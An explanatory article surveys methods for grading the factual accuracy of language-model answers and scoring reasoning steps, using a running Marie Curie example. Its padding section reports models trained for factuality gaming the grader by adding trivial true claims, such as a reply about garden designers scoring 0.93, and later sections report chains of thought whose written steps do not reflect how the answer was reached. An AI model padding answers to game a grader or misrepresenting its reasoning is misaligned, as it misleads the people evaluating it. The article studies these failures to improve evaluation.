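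If a grader ignores every claim that lacks evidence, a model can fill a biography with invented details that nobody can check. Counting contradicted and unverifiable claims separately is safer. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) uses four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough information, and conflicting evidence. A program then checks whether the judge's reply justifies its verdict. For example, a "supported" verdict stands only if the judge rated at least one passage as supporting the claim with a confidence of 0.6 or more, and reported that the evidence covers everything the claim asserts. Otherwise, the verdict becomes "not enough information". When a claim reports what somebody said, a second model call checks whether the passages establish who said it and when.

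The two kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart, as with the uranium claim. The Nobel committee's reason for the 1911 prize names radium and polonium but doesn't explicitly exclude uranium. A strict judge might answer "not enough information", while one that treats the stated reason as complete would answer "refuted". A page stating that Klaproth identified uranium in 1789 makes "refuted" much easier to defend.

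### The judge's own knowledge

The check that uses the least compute is to show the judge a claim and ask whether it is true. This would probably catch the uranium error, but it is risky for less familiar claims, as the first two rows of the table show. A false claim usually sounds plausible, and a judge with nothing to compare it with may accept it for that reason.

In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) found a similar bias when judges graded whole answers. They had eleven models grade the answers that three other, mostly weaker models gave to multiple-choice questions, mathematics problems and writing tasks. Every judge overestimated the share of correct answers, by 11 to 22 percentage points.

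Knowing the answer to a question also helped the judges less than one might expect. For each judge and each of three sets of questions, Lin and colleagues calculated the correlation between answering a question correctly and correctly grading another model's answer to it. They adjusted for whether that answer was right, because judges graded right answers much more accurately. The correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of the 33 combinations of judge and question set.

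Their remedy is to have the judge answer the question first and then grade the other model's answer against its own. This raised the correlation by about 0.35 on average. A judge that has just written "radium and polonium" can compare that with the other model's answer of "uranium". This could also work for single claims if the judge answered "What did Curie win the 1911 prize for?" before seeing the claim.

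But nobody has checked the judge's answer, so it is not a reference answer in the usual sense. If the judge writes "radium and uranium", it will accept the false claim and probably mark down a correct answer that mentions polonium. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the method improved grading only for judges that could answer more than half of the questions on their own. Lin and colleagues expect that threshold to vary between question sets.

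The higher correlation means that a judge tends to grade well when it knows the answer and badly when it doesn't. The correlation is therefore more useful for choosing a judge than as evidence that the grades are right. Like a reference answer, an answer the judge writes itself seems best suited to questions with one right answer.

### Repeated samples from the same model

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) bases a score on the idea that a model's guesses vary from one answer to the next. The method generates 20 more answers, with the model set to choose words more randomly. For each sentence in the original answer, a judge reads the new answers one at a time and says whether each supports the sentence.

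A "yes" counts as 0, a "no" as 1, and any other reply as 0.5. The score is the average,

S = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₀) / 20,

where each x is the result for one new answer. A high score means that the sentence is probably wrong. If two of the 20 new answers say that Curie won the 1911 prize for uranium, the uranium claim scores 18/20, or 0.9. If all 20 mention radium, the radium claim scores 0.

Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, mostly about people. Its scores correlated at 0.78 with human ratings of the passages' accuracy. Four new answers worked almost as well as 20, with a correlation of 0.76. When the judge instead compared each sentence with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, the correlation rose to 0.86. A good document is therefore better evidence than repeated samples, but samples are available when no document is.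 Checking the seven Curie claims against 20 new answers takes 140 calls to the judge.

SelfCheckGPT scores whole sentences, while *FactSelfCheck* (2025) applies the same idea to individual facts. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* compares several such methods and finds that scoring claims generally works better than scoring sentences. Checking whether each new answer implies the claim worked as well as or better than more complicated measures.

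*IUQ* (2026) adds that one doubtful claim should reduce trust in the claims that follow it, with less effect on claims further away. This makes sense if errors lead to more errors. A model that has just written that Curie discovered uranium might go on to describe how she did it. In the biographies from the FActScore study, later claims were more often unsupported, which fits this pattern.

Here too, a claim can be unsupported without being false. Suppose only eight of the 20 new answers mention that Curie shared the 1903 prize with Becquerel, because the question didn't ask who shared it. The claim then scores 0.6 and looks doubtful, although it is true and none of the new answers contradicts it. Another version of SelfCheckGPT compares how likely a new answer is to contradict the sentence with how likely it is to imply it, ignoring the chance that it does neither. That should help with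 omissions, but this version did slightly worse overall, with a correlation of 0.74.

The formula also shows why repeated samples can't catch an error the model makes every time. Let p be the probability that a new answer contains the uranium claim. If the judge reads every answer correctly, the average score over many answers will be close to 1 − p. If every answer contains the claim, p is 1 and the score is 0, the same as for the true claim about radium. Generating a thousand answers instead of 20 gives a better estimate of p, but p measures only how often the model makes the claim.

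Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They used short trivia and science questions, and called an error self-consistent if 15 new answers all had the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. Among other methods, they tested semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning and measures how much they vary. They scored each method by how often it ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, so guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors. It can score below 0.5 because a model's right answers sometimes vary and so look more suspicious than self-consistent errors, which by definition never vary.

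Larger models may not solve the problem. In the 2024 Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger models made far fewer of the errors that vary, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more.

Asking a different model is more promising. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues trained a small program to spot errors from the internal activity of a second model as it processed the first model's answer. When they combined its output with that of a similar program for the first model, they detected self-consistent errors better for all four models they tested. If one model had learned that Curie's second prize was for uranium, a second model would therefore have a fair chance of exposing the mistake, unless both had learned it from the same source.

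## Combining claim verdicts into a score

With good evidence, a grader should mark six of the seven claims in the Curie answer true and the uranium claim false. Turning those verdicts into a score requires deciding how much each claim counts and how much to deduct for omissions.

### Precision and F1@K

Factual precision is the simplest score. If an answer makes T claims and the evidence supports S of them,

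P = S / T = 6/7 ≈ 0.86.

Because precision ignores omissions, SAFE, the checker that relies on Google searches, came with another formula, F1@K, which also depends on how much an answer says. K is the number of supported claims that a complete answer should contain. Recall is the share of K that the answer reaches, up to a maximum of 1:

R = min(1, S / K).

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two:

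F1@K = 2PR / (P + R).

With K = 8, the Curie answer has a recall of 6/8, or 0.75, and an F1@K of 0.80. When S is at most K, the formula simplifies to 2S / (T + K), here 12/15, so all supported claims count equally. Adding either Curie's birth in Warsaw or the missing claim about polonium would raise the score to 14/16, or about 0.88.

The score also depends heavily on K. The Curie answer gets 0.92 with K = 5 and 0.44 with K = 20. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) describes a task where K is easy to choose, because the user supplies the claims that the text must include and K is the number of those claims. Most questions come with no such list. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines K as the number of supported facts a user wants, but a benchmark usually has no user to ask. For VeriScore, Song and colleagues set K to the median number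 of claims per answer across all the tested models' answers to one kind of question. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims instead, which can be much lower. In one set of biographies by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, answers contained an average of 27.6 claims, and web searches supported only 12.0 of them.

Using either median means assuming that models typically write about the right amount and that all questions of one kind need equally long answers. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) object in *Beyond Precision* that the right number of facts depends on the question and on how much detail the asker wants, and that you can't tell what either requires from how models usually answer.

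The Llama biographies come from *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), which also reports how much K matters. The same answers were scored with several values of K, each the median for a different group of models. As K rose from 5 to 29, Llama's score on biographies fell from 0.442 to 0.331. The ranking of the models that wrote full-length answers stayed the same. But one training method's small improvement over the original Llama was statistically significant with K = 20 and not with K = 23, and adding one model to the group was enough to change K by that much.

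A low K can also inflate a poor answer's score. In an example from *FactReasoner* (2025), the evidence supports only 6 of 14 claims, a precision of 0.43. With K = 7, recall is 0.86 and F1@K is 0.57. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) call K "semi-arbitrary" and report precision and the number of supported claims separately. That avoids choosing K, but a model can still raise both numbers by adding easy claims.

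### Padding and repetition

An answer may contain trivial claims such as "Marie Curie was a person" and "Marie Curie won a prize", or a careless splitter may produce them. Adding three such claims to the Curie answer would raise its precision to 9/10. With K = 8, recall would reach its maximum and F1@K would rise from 0.80 to 0.95, although the reader would have learned nothing new.

Models trained to score well do something similar. Amatya and colleagues asked one for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. It wrote that it had no information about him, then added that garden designers plan gardens and consider climate and soil. Those claims are true, and the reply scored 0.93 for factuality, where the maximum is just under 1. In another biography, VeriScore twice credited the claim that the subject was a community leader.

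The researchers then had a language model remove claims it judged irrelevant to the question. Among models that wrote full-length answers, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on more varied questions. The true effect is probably smaller, because in a sample that two of the researchers labelled by hand, the filter was correct for 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed.

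Chen and colleagues measured how padding affects the quality of whole answers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with different rewards and had GPT-4o compare the trained models' answers with those of the original model.

| What training rewarded | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
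| Precision and number of supported claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The model with the highest precision and the most supported claims wrote the least popular answers, because it added true, general statements that had little to do with the question. The relevance reward came from a judge that compared whole answers, so in this case holistic grading corrected a fault in claim-level grading.

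### Weighting claims by information

One defence against padding is to weight each claim by its surprisal. If wᵢ is the weight of claim i, and vᵢ is 1 when the evidence supports the claim and 0 when it doesn't,

weighted precision = Σ wᵢvᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

The weights below are invented for illustration.

| Claim | Weight in bits | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Was a scientist | 0.2 | true |
| 2. Won the 1903 physics prize | 2 | true |
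| 3. Shared it with Pierre Curie and Becquerel | 2 | true |
| 4. Won it for work on radioactivity | 1.8 | true |
| 5. Won the 1911 chemistry prize | 2 | true |
| 6. Won it for discovering radium | 2 | true |
| 7. Won it for discovering uranium | 4 | false |

A weight of 0.2 bits means a reader would have given the claim a probability of about 87% before seeing it, and 4 bits means one chance in 16. The true claims carry 10 of the 14 bits, so weighted precision is about 0.71 (10/14). Adding three true but trivial claims at 0.2 bits each raises weighted precision only to about 0.73 (10.6/14.6), while plain precision rises to 0.90.

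Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, use surprisal a little differently, to choose which claims to grade. Their method, also called CORE, works between the splitter and the checker. It starts from a short list of statements that would be true of almost any subject, such as "Marie Curie is a person" or "Marie Curie is famous". A small model estimates how likely each claim in the answer is, given each of these statements. The claim's weight is

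w(c) = min over h of −log p(c | h),

where c is the claim and h is one of the general statements. Taking the minimum means that a claim gets a low weight if any one of the statements makes it likely.

CORE then selects the set of claims with the highest total weight, subject to two conditions. No claim in the set may imply another, which removes repetition. At least a chosen share of the claims must also follow from the text they came from, which limits the splitter's mistakes. A checker such as FActScore grades the selected claims and counts them equally.

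In the Curie answer, claims 6 and 7 say what the 1911 chemistry prize was for, which implies that Curie won it, so claim 5 is redundant. Claims 3 and 4 likewise make claim 2 redundant. CORE would probably keep claims 3, 4, 6 and 7, of which three are true, for a precision of 75%. It would reject the padding about Curie being a person and winning a prize, so this wouldn't change the score.

To test the method, Jiang and colleagues trained two models to write bad biographies. Some biographies contained only obvious facts, and others repeated a few easy ones.

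| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |

GPT-2, a model from 2019, has little information about most people, yet without CORE it scored well above Mistral's genuine attempts. In another test, the researchers took ordinary biographies, made about half of the supported claims false, and added filler. With enough filler, the altered biographies got a higher FActScore than the originals, but this never happened when CORE was used.

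CORE barely changed the scores of ordinary answers about culture and geography, but it lowered those of ordinary medical answers from 83.4% to 71.3%. Jiang and colleagues didn't have people check whether the adjusted scores were more accurate, so it is unclear whether that drop corrects an inflated score. They also warn that CORE could miss other kinds of filler. For instance, a claim about what garden designers do doesn't follow from "Diego Suarez is a person", so CORE might well keep it. An optional relevance check handles such cases by giving claims from irrelevant sentences zero weight.

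### Where surprisal goes wrong

A score that added up the bits in an answer without checking its claims would give the uranium error more credit than any other claim in the Curie answer. Weighted precision avoids this, but a checker's mistake can change it more than it changes plain precision. If the checker accepts the uranium claim, plain precision rises from 0.86 to 1, while weighted precision rises from 0.71 to 1.

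Common misconceptions cause the opposite problem, because surprisal gives the least weight to the false claims that readers are most likely to believe. Suppose the answer also said Curie was born in France. That is false, but many readers would expect it, so it might carry only 0.5 bits. Plain precision would fall from 0.86 to 0.75, but weighted precision would fall only from 0.71 to 0.69.

A surprising claim can also be true but irrelevant. Curie's notebooks are still radioactive, which few readers would expect. If that claim carried 6 bits, adding it would raise weighted precision from 10/14 (0.71) to 16/20 (0.80), although it doesn't help explain why she won two prizes. *MAD-Fact* (2025) uses the same weighted formula but bases the weights on a ranking of facts by importance. That ranking would probably put the notebooks near the bottom, but someone has to decide what is important.

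### Estimating coverage without an answer key

No weighting of the seven claims would show that the answer omits polonium. To detect the omission, a grader needs a list of what the answer should contain. *MinosEval* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes this list from a reference answer, but a grader can also derive one from the question or from documents.

Researchers who evaluate search engines have tried deriving grading criteria from the question. *Pencils Down! Automatic Rubric-based Evaluation of Retrieve/Generate Systems* (Farzi and Dietz, 2024) describes RUBRIC, which has GPT-3.5 break a query into smaller questions that a good response should answer. For "When did rock'n'roll begin?", these included who the pioneers were and whether historians agree on a date. A second model then rates how well each passage of the response answers each of the smaller questions, from 0 to 5.

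RUBRIC rates each passage by the question it answers best, which can give odd results. A dictionary entry got a 5 for naming Elvis Presley as the King of Rock and Roll. A passage that dated the first rock'n'roll song to 1951 got a 4, although it answered the original query more precisely.

RUBRIC grew out of an earlier method, EXAM, which took multiple-choice questions from school textbooks and checked the answers against a key. Farzi and Dietz (2024), in *EXAM++*, replace these with generated questions and no longer need a key. Their coverage score is

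EXAM-Cover = (questions that at least one passage answers well enough) / (all questions),

where "well enough" means reaching a minimum grade. The score counts only a fixed number of passages, such as 20, so that a system can't improve it by writing endlessly.

The flawed Curie answer names both prizes and gives a reason for each, so it could score 100%. The model that grades the passages uses only the text it is given, so it could accept "radium and uranium" because it clearly answers a question about the 1911 prize, even though it is wrong. This kind of coverage score therefore needs a separate check for truth.

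Farzi and Dietz want people to decide when a list of questions is complete. A human judge would check the generated questions, add missing ones and revise the list when a better system's answers contain something new. The questions stay secret so systems can't write their answers to fit them. But Farzi and Dietz mainly tested the automatic version and left a study with human judges for later. The automatic version's rankings of search systems agreed with those from traditional human judgements, but that doesn't show any single list was complete.

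Jafari and colleagues argue that questions often don't specify all the facts an answer needs, so they build the list of needed facts from documents. Their method searches for pages about the question, extracts facts from them and merges duplicates. A judge then gives each fact two ratings from 1 to 5, one for its relevance to the question and one for how central it is to the subject. The method converts both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and uses their weighted sum as the fact's importance. Coverage is the total importance of the facts that the answer includes, divided by the total importance of all the facts on the list.

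The Curie answer includes every fact on the earlier list of five except polonium. If a judge rates polonium 3 for both relevance and centrality and rates the other facts 5 for both, and the two ratings count equally, polonium has an importance of 0.5 and each of the others has an importance of 1. Coverage is then 4/4.5, or 89%, compared with 80% when all five facts count equally.

Jafari and colleagues tested six models on questions written from web pages and encyclopedia articles. When all facts counted equally, no model covered more than 8.5% of them on average. The models covered a larger share of the most important facts, so part of the shortfall probably comes from lists full of minor details. The lists also depend largely on the search engine, because they can't include facts missing from its results. *MAD-Fact* adds a correction factor to its recall formula to partly account for incomplete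 lists.

Checklists can also cover qualities unrelated to facts. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) replaces rating scales with yes-or-no questions such as "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?" The score is the share of "yes" answers, so 15 out of 20 gives 0.75. People choose which aspects of quality to cover and write the first questions. GPT-4o then adds variations and more detailed questions, and a filter removes repetitive or irrelevant ones. Lee and colleagues had tried letting a model choose the aspects, but the results often didn't match what the benchmark was supposed to measure.

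The CheckEval paper compares its method with G-Eval, in which a judge gives one rating for each broad quality, such as fluency. Across 12 judge models, the average correlation with human ratings was 0.10 higher with CheckEval, and agreement between judge models was 0.45 higher. With GPT-4o as the judge, the correlation on news summaries rose from 0.32 to 0.50. But with Mistral Small as the judge, the correlation on a set of conversations fell from 0.58 to 0.47.

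Judges evidently disagree less when questions are narrower, but they can agree on every answer to a checklist that omits something important. CheckEval also applies the same questions to every text in a task, so it can test whether a summary is fluent but not whether a particular answer should have mentioned polonium.

### Errors that should outweigh everything else

If one of an answer's T claims is false, precision is (T − 1)/T. That gives 86% for seven claims and 97% for 30, whatever the false claim says. Suppose someone asks how many planets the solar system has, and a model answers nine, then correctly describes the eight planets at length. The answer would get a high score despite being wrong about the only thing the person asked.

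Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, measured this with 6,733 questions. They had GPT-4o answer each question, then rewrite the answer twice, once without its most important fact and once with that fact changed. For example, "Apache" became "Sioux" in the first sentence of an answer about Geronimo's tribe.

For questions with a single answer, falsifying the key fact lowered the average FActScore only from 82.6% to 76.6%. The first few claims in the altered answers had a precision of about 60%, but the true claims that followed raised the average.

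An alternative, VITAL, has a model label each claim as vital, okay or less important for answering the question, without considering whether it is true. Altering answers to make the key fact false lowered precision for the vital claims alone from 72.8% to 48.7%. A stricter version flags an answer if any vital claim lacks support. It flagged 89.5% of the altered answers, but also 45.0% of the originals.

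Some of those originals must have contained real errors, but under a rule this strict, a single mistake by the checker can also flag an answer. The originals had about four vital claims each. If a checker wrongly rejects one true claim in ten, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 34% (1 − 0.9⁴) of answers whose four vital claims are all true. The flag therefore seems better for choosing answers for a person to review than for failing them automatically.

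Omissions are harder to catch, because an answer that leaves out the key fact may contain no false claims. The average FActScore was almost the same with and without that fact. VITAL therefore also flags missing facts, using a list drawn from documents. It flagged 68.1% of the answers without the key fact, but also 54.3% of the original answers.

How much an error matters depends on the question. The uranium claim makes an answer to "What did Marie Curie win the 1911 prize for?" wrong, but it matters much less if the question is whether she won more than one Nobel Prize. Open-ended questions such as "Tell me about George Washington" have no single key fact. For these questions, the model labelled about 11 claims per answer as vital, and precision for those claims fell only from 82.7% to 75.4% when one important fact was false. Wanner and colleagues also considered weighting each claim by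 importance, but they leave open where the weights should come from.

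## Measuring what each step of an answer adds

Weighted precision treats an answer as an unordered list of claims. That suits a biography, but in an argument a later step may repeat an earlier one or depend on it. Many language models write out such an argument, called a chain of thought, before giving a final answer. A grader can score the chain in order, crediting each step only for information about the final answer that earlier steps did not supply.

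### The chain rule

Let A be the final answer and S₁ to Sₙ the steps. The chain rule for mutual information divides the information that the whole chain shares with the answer among the steps:

I(A; S₁, …, Sₙ) = I(A; S₁) + I(A; S₂ | S₁) + … + I(A; Sₙ | S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁).

The vertical bar means "given", so the second term is what S₂ adds for someone who has already read S₁. Each term is an average over many cases. For a single chain, the grader uses the change in the log probability of the answer a to the question q:

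gain of step i = log₂ p(a | q, s₁ … sᵢ) − log₂ p(a | q, s₁ … sᵢ₋₁).

The grader gets the probabilities from a language model by cutting the chain off after each step and measuring how likely the model is to give the answer a at that point.

Suppose the question is which of four people won Nobel Prizes in two different sciences: Marie Curie, Linus Pauling, John Bardeen or Frederick Sanger. Before any reasoning, the model gives each name a probability of 0.25. The probabilities in the table are invented.

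| Step | Probability of "Curie" after the step | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Bardeen won both his prizes in physics, and Sanger won both his in chemistry. | 0.5 | +1 |
| 2. So it can't be Bardeen or Sanger. | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3. Pauling applied quantum physics to chemistry, so one of his prizes was probably in physics. | 0.25 | −1 |
| 4. In fact, Pauling's prizes were for chemistry and peace, and peace isn't a science. | 1.0 | +2 |

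Step 2 repeats what step 1 implied and adds nothing. Step 3 is misdirection, which moves half of Curie's probability to Pauling. Step 4 raises Curie's probability to 1.0. The gains and losses add up to 2 bits, or log₂(1.0/0.25), because the probabilities in between cancel out. Repetition therefore can't raise the total, as it can when a grader counts claims. But a grader that added up only the positive gains would give this chain 3 bits, rewarding the misdirection because it left step 4 more probability to recover.

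A step's credit also depends on its position. If step 4 had come first, it would have ruled out one of four candidates, raising Curie's probability from a quarter to a third, and its credit would have been about 0.42 bits. A step that only prepares for a later one, such as defining a symbol, may get no credit even if it is necessary to the argument.

The scores also depend on the model that supplies the probabilities. If that model already gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 before the first step, the whole chain can add at most 0.015 bits, however good the reasoning is.

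### Confident chains that end in a wrong answer

The formula doesn't require the final answer to be correct. Suppose step 4 had instead been "Pauling's second prize was in physics", raising the probability of "Pauling" to 0.99. If we score the four steps by the probability of "Pauling", they earn about +1, 0, +0.6 and +0.4, again about 2 bits in total, so steps toward the wrong answer count as progress. If we score them by the probability of "Curie", which might have fallen to 0.01, the same chain earns about −4.6 bits.

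A grader without the correct answer can also measure how much each step reduces the model's uncertainty over the possible answers. *Think or Not?* (2025) defines a step's information gain this way, alongside a version that uses the correct answer. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, the average surprisal of the possible answers. After step 2, Curie and Pauling each have a probability of 0.5, so the entropy is 1 bit. The misdirection in step 3 changes the probabilities to 0.25 for Curie, the correct answer, and 0.75 for Pauling. This lowers the entropy to 0.81 bits, so the model is more certain even though the correct answer is now half as likely.

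Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* that falling entropy doesn't by itself imply progress towards a correct answer. The assumption in the title is that steps that reduce the model's uncertainty also raise the log probability of a correct answer, on average. They tested it on 16 open models with four sets of mathematics and science questions. It did not hold reliably for models with only general training. It generally held better after further training on worked solutions or with reinforcement learning, but it could weaken when the questions were too hard for the model. This limit matters for grading without reference answers because hard questions often have no answer key.

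A cheaper signal is how predictable a step is from the text before it. *Making Slow Thinking Faster* (2025) proves that

I(Sⱼ; A | all other steps) ≤ H(Sⱼ | earlier steps),

where H is entropy. A step that anyone could have predicted can therefore add little about the answer that the rest of the chain lacks. The reverse doesn't hold, because a surprising step can still be irrelevant.

### Informative steps and correct steps

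A step can be correct but uninformative, like step 2, or incorrect but still raise the probability of an answer, like step 3. *ReCEval* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) scores correctness and informativeness separately, and neither score requires the correct final answer.

ReCEval measures informativeness by applying the gain formula to whatever answer the chain reaches. To measure correctness, a program splits each step into premises and a conclusion, and a model trained to recognise implication estimates the probability that the premises imply the conclusion. ReCEval also checks whether the conclusion contradicts the question or any earlier conclusion, and subtracts the highest probability of a contradiction from 1. On each measure, the chain gets the lowest score among its steps.

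One of the paper's examples is a chain of reasoning about what keeps the Moon in orbit. The first step is that the Moon is a moon and the Earth is a planet, "so the moon and earth are planets". This conclusion doesn't follow, and it wouldn't help explain the Moon's orbit even if it did.

To test the method, Prasad and colleagues planted errors in human-written chains and measured how well each score separated faulty chains from sound ones, using a correlation with a maximum of 1. For invented facts, ReCEval's correctness measures reached 0.89, while the best measure in ROSCOE, an earlier set, reached 0.62. For irrelevant sentences, ReCEval's informativeness measure reached 0.67, against 0.54 for ROSCOE. ROSCOE was better at catching word-for-word repetition, at 0.83 against 0.66.

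Real errors were harder to detect. On model-written solutions to school mathematics problems, the correctness score had a correlation of only 0.36 with human ratings of overall quality, compared with 0.30 for the informativeness score and 0.28 for the best ROSCOE measure.

Prasad and colleagues also looked at whether good chains make progress at every step. Among the human-written chains, 72.7% had a positive gain at every step, compared with 35% to 39% of chains with an added repetition, paraphrase or irrelevant sentence. Because some steps only prepare for later ones, the researchers also scored every run of three consecutive steps together. On this test, 92.0% of the human-written chains passed, but so did 81% to 83% of the chains with an added sentence.

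The two measures work best together. When an older model wrote 20 solutions to each problem and ReCEval chose one, accuracy was 18.7% with informativeness alone, 19.6% with correctness alone and 20.5% with both. The model's single default solution was right 17.3% of the time.

A judge can also rate informativeness directly. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3 rate written solutions from 1 to 5 on five qualities, without reference answers. For informativeness, the model judged whether the solution included "the essential steps and intermediate calculations needed to verify the final answer". This measures the completeness of the whole solution, not what each step adds. Logic and factual accuracy are rated separately, so a thorough solution with a wrong answer could score well on informativeness. The definition also doesn't penalize repetition.

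Li and colleagues' main proposal, Representation-as-a-Judge, predicts DeepSeek-V3's ratings from the internal activity of a much smaller model. Simple classifiers scored roughly 50% to 60% on F1, a measure of accuracy, when predicting the exact rating, and 80% to 90% when separating ratings of 4 or 5 from the rest. The study treated DeepSeek-V3's ratings as correct, so these scores measure how well the predictions match those ratings, even where the ratings are wrong.

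Other methods look only for the first wrong step. Models that grade steps usually learn from human labels or from whether the final answer was correct. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) train a grader without either. They put a plus sign after each step before a suspected error and a minus sign after the wrong step, then measure the probability a language model assigns to those signs. They score many solutions together so that the model can use the earlier ones as examples. They then train the grader to choose the error positions that make the signs most probable.

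On four sets of mathematics solutions, the trained grader's F1 for locating the first error, or recognising that there was none, ranged from 39.8 to 58.3. The same model got 26.6 to 49.8 when it scored one solution at a time. When the trained grader picked the best of eight solutions, its choice was right 60.1% of the time, about the same as with a grader trained on human step labels (60.0%). At least one of the eight was right 69.1% of the time, so both graders passed over a correct solution for a wrong one about 9% of the time. Because the training signal comes entirely from the model's own judgement, the trained grader will probably still miss errors that the model consistently accepts.

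### Scoring towards the correct answer

A known final answer makes step scores more trustworthy, and it is much easier to obtain than a label for every step. Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, train a second model to predict the correct answer from an unfinished chain. A step's information gain is how much it reduces that model's prediction loss. They show that the exact average gain equals the conditional mutual information in the chain rule, so it can't be negative, although a step's gain in a single chain can be negative.

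In one test, Llama 3 8B received two numbers below 100,000, x and y, and had to calculate 3x, then 2y, then 3x + 2y. Ton and colleagues compared their method with a classifier that estimates the chance of a correct final answer after each step, and with Math-Shepherd, which restarts the chain from each step many times and counts how often it reaches the correct answer.

| | 3x | 2y | 3x + 2y |
|---|---|---|---|
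| Llama's accuracy | 80% | 98% | 42% |
| Information gain | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.027 |
| Classifier's estimate | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Restarts ending correctly | 6.8% | 5.9% | 0.07% |

Only information gain clearly identifies the addition as the step that goes wrong. Llama mostly failed when one number was large and the other small, so the classifier could predict the failure from the question, and its estimate did not change from step to step. Math-Shepherd gave the first two steps low scores because Llama usually got the addition wrong afterwards.

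Scores for individual steps are noisier. On GPT-4 solutions to competition problems, the average gain was 0.168 for steps people had labelled correct and 0.058 for those labelled wrong. A cut-off on the gain caught 84% of the wrong steps but flagged 37% of the correct ones. The method therefore seems better at showing which operation a model struggles with across many problems than at proving that a particular step is wrong.

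The gain in the correct answer's probability is also a poor measure of a step on its own. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, Lee, Hong and Lee (2026) trained a step grader on that gain alone, and it ranked a correct step above a wrong one only 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing. When they subtracted the average gain for several plausible wrong answers from the training signal, the figure rose to 76.5%. One possible reason is that a step such as "the answer must be a whole number" makes both right and wrong numbers more likely. Training on labels based on repeated restarts gave 75.9%, but the labels took about six times as long to produce.

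*PACR* (2025) gives some evidence that gains reflect the quality of the reasoning as well as its result. The probability of the correct answer rose more steadily in chains that ended correctly. Among those chains, it rose more steadily when the reasoning was coherent than when it was faulty.

The same approach works when a step is a web search. *IG-Search* (2026) compares the log probability of the correct answer given the real search results with its average given random documents. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) describes a search that received a reward of −0.915 because it returned pages about a song when the question was about a magazine. A useful search can receive credit even if the model later makes a mistake, which would not happen if the grade were based only on the final answer.

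### Whether the written steps produced the answer

A gain shows how the text so far changes a model's answer, but not whether the model reached that answer the way the text describes.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) stopped reasoning chains after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. They kept only chains where the reasoning had clearly increased the model's confidence. In gpt-oss-20b's solutions to mathematics problems, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so a single sentence usually settled the answer. The model often questioned and rechecked that answer afterwards, but this had almost no effect on it. The decisive sentence came 43% to 68% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's chains, depending on the type of problem, but only 13% to 23% of the way through a Gemma model's.

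They also changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains. When they altered 20% of the numbers in the text up to the decisive sentence and removed the rest of the chain, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs. It stayed the same in 95% when they altered 20% of the numbers only after that sentence.

Later steps with no gain may still be useful to a reader. For example, checking a calculation may not change the model's answer, but it can help someone else trust it. A grader that deletes or penalises every such step would make the chain shorter but harder to verify.

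Other studies report more mixed results. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) reports that steps that affect the answer are often mixed in with decorative ones, rather than all coming before a single turning point. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed steps one at a time from the chains of 16 models. On five of six tasks, 74% to 88% of the steps written by OpenAI's o4-mini were necessary for its answer, but most of the models wrote largely decorative steps. Differences between the tests may explain part of the disagreement, since cutting a chain short shows when the answer settles, while removing one step shows whether the remaining text can make up for it.

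How much the written steps add also depends on the question's difficulty. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that on easier questions the final answer could be read from a model's internal activity long before the text revealed it, while on harder ones the written steps brought real gains. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes predict, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would use a tool. Altering the model's internal activity flipped the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning then often justified the new decision.

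An early, stable answer isn't a sign of accuracy. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) points out that measures of when an answer stabilizes track the answer the model will eventually give, which may be wrong. In an example from *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026), the correct option was slightly ahead before the reasoning began, but a wrong option took the lead within the first quarter of the reasoning and kept it to the end.

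### From steps to turns in a conversation

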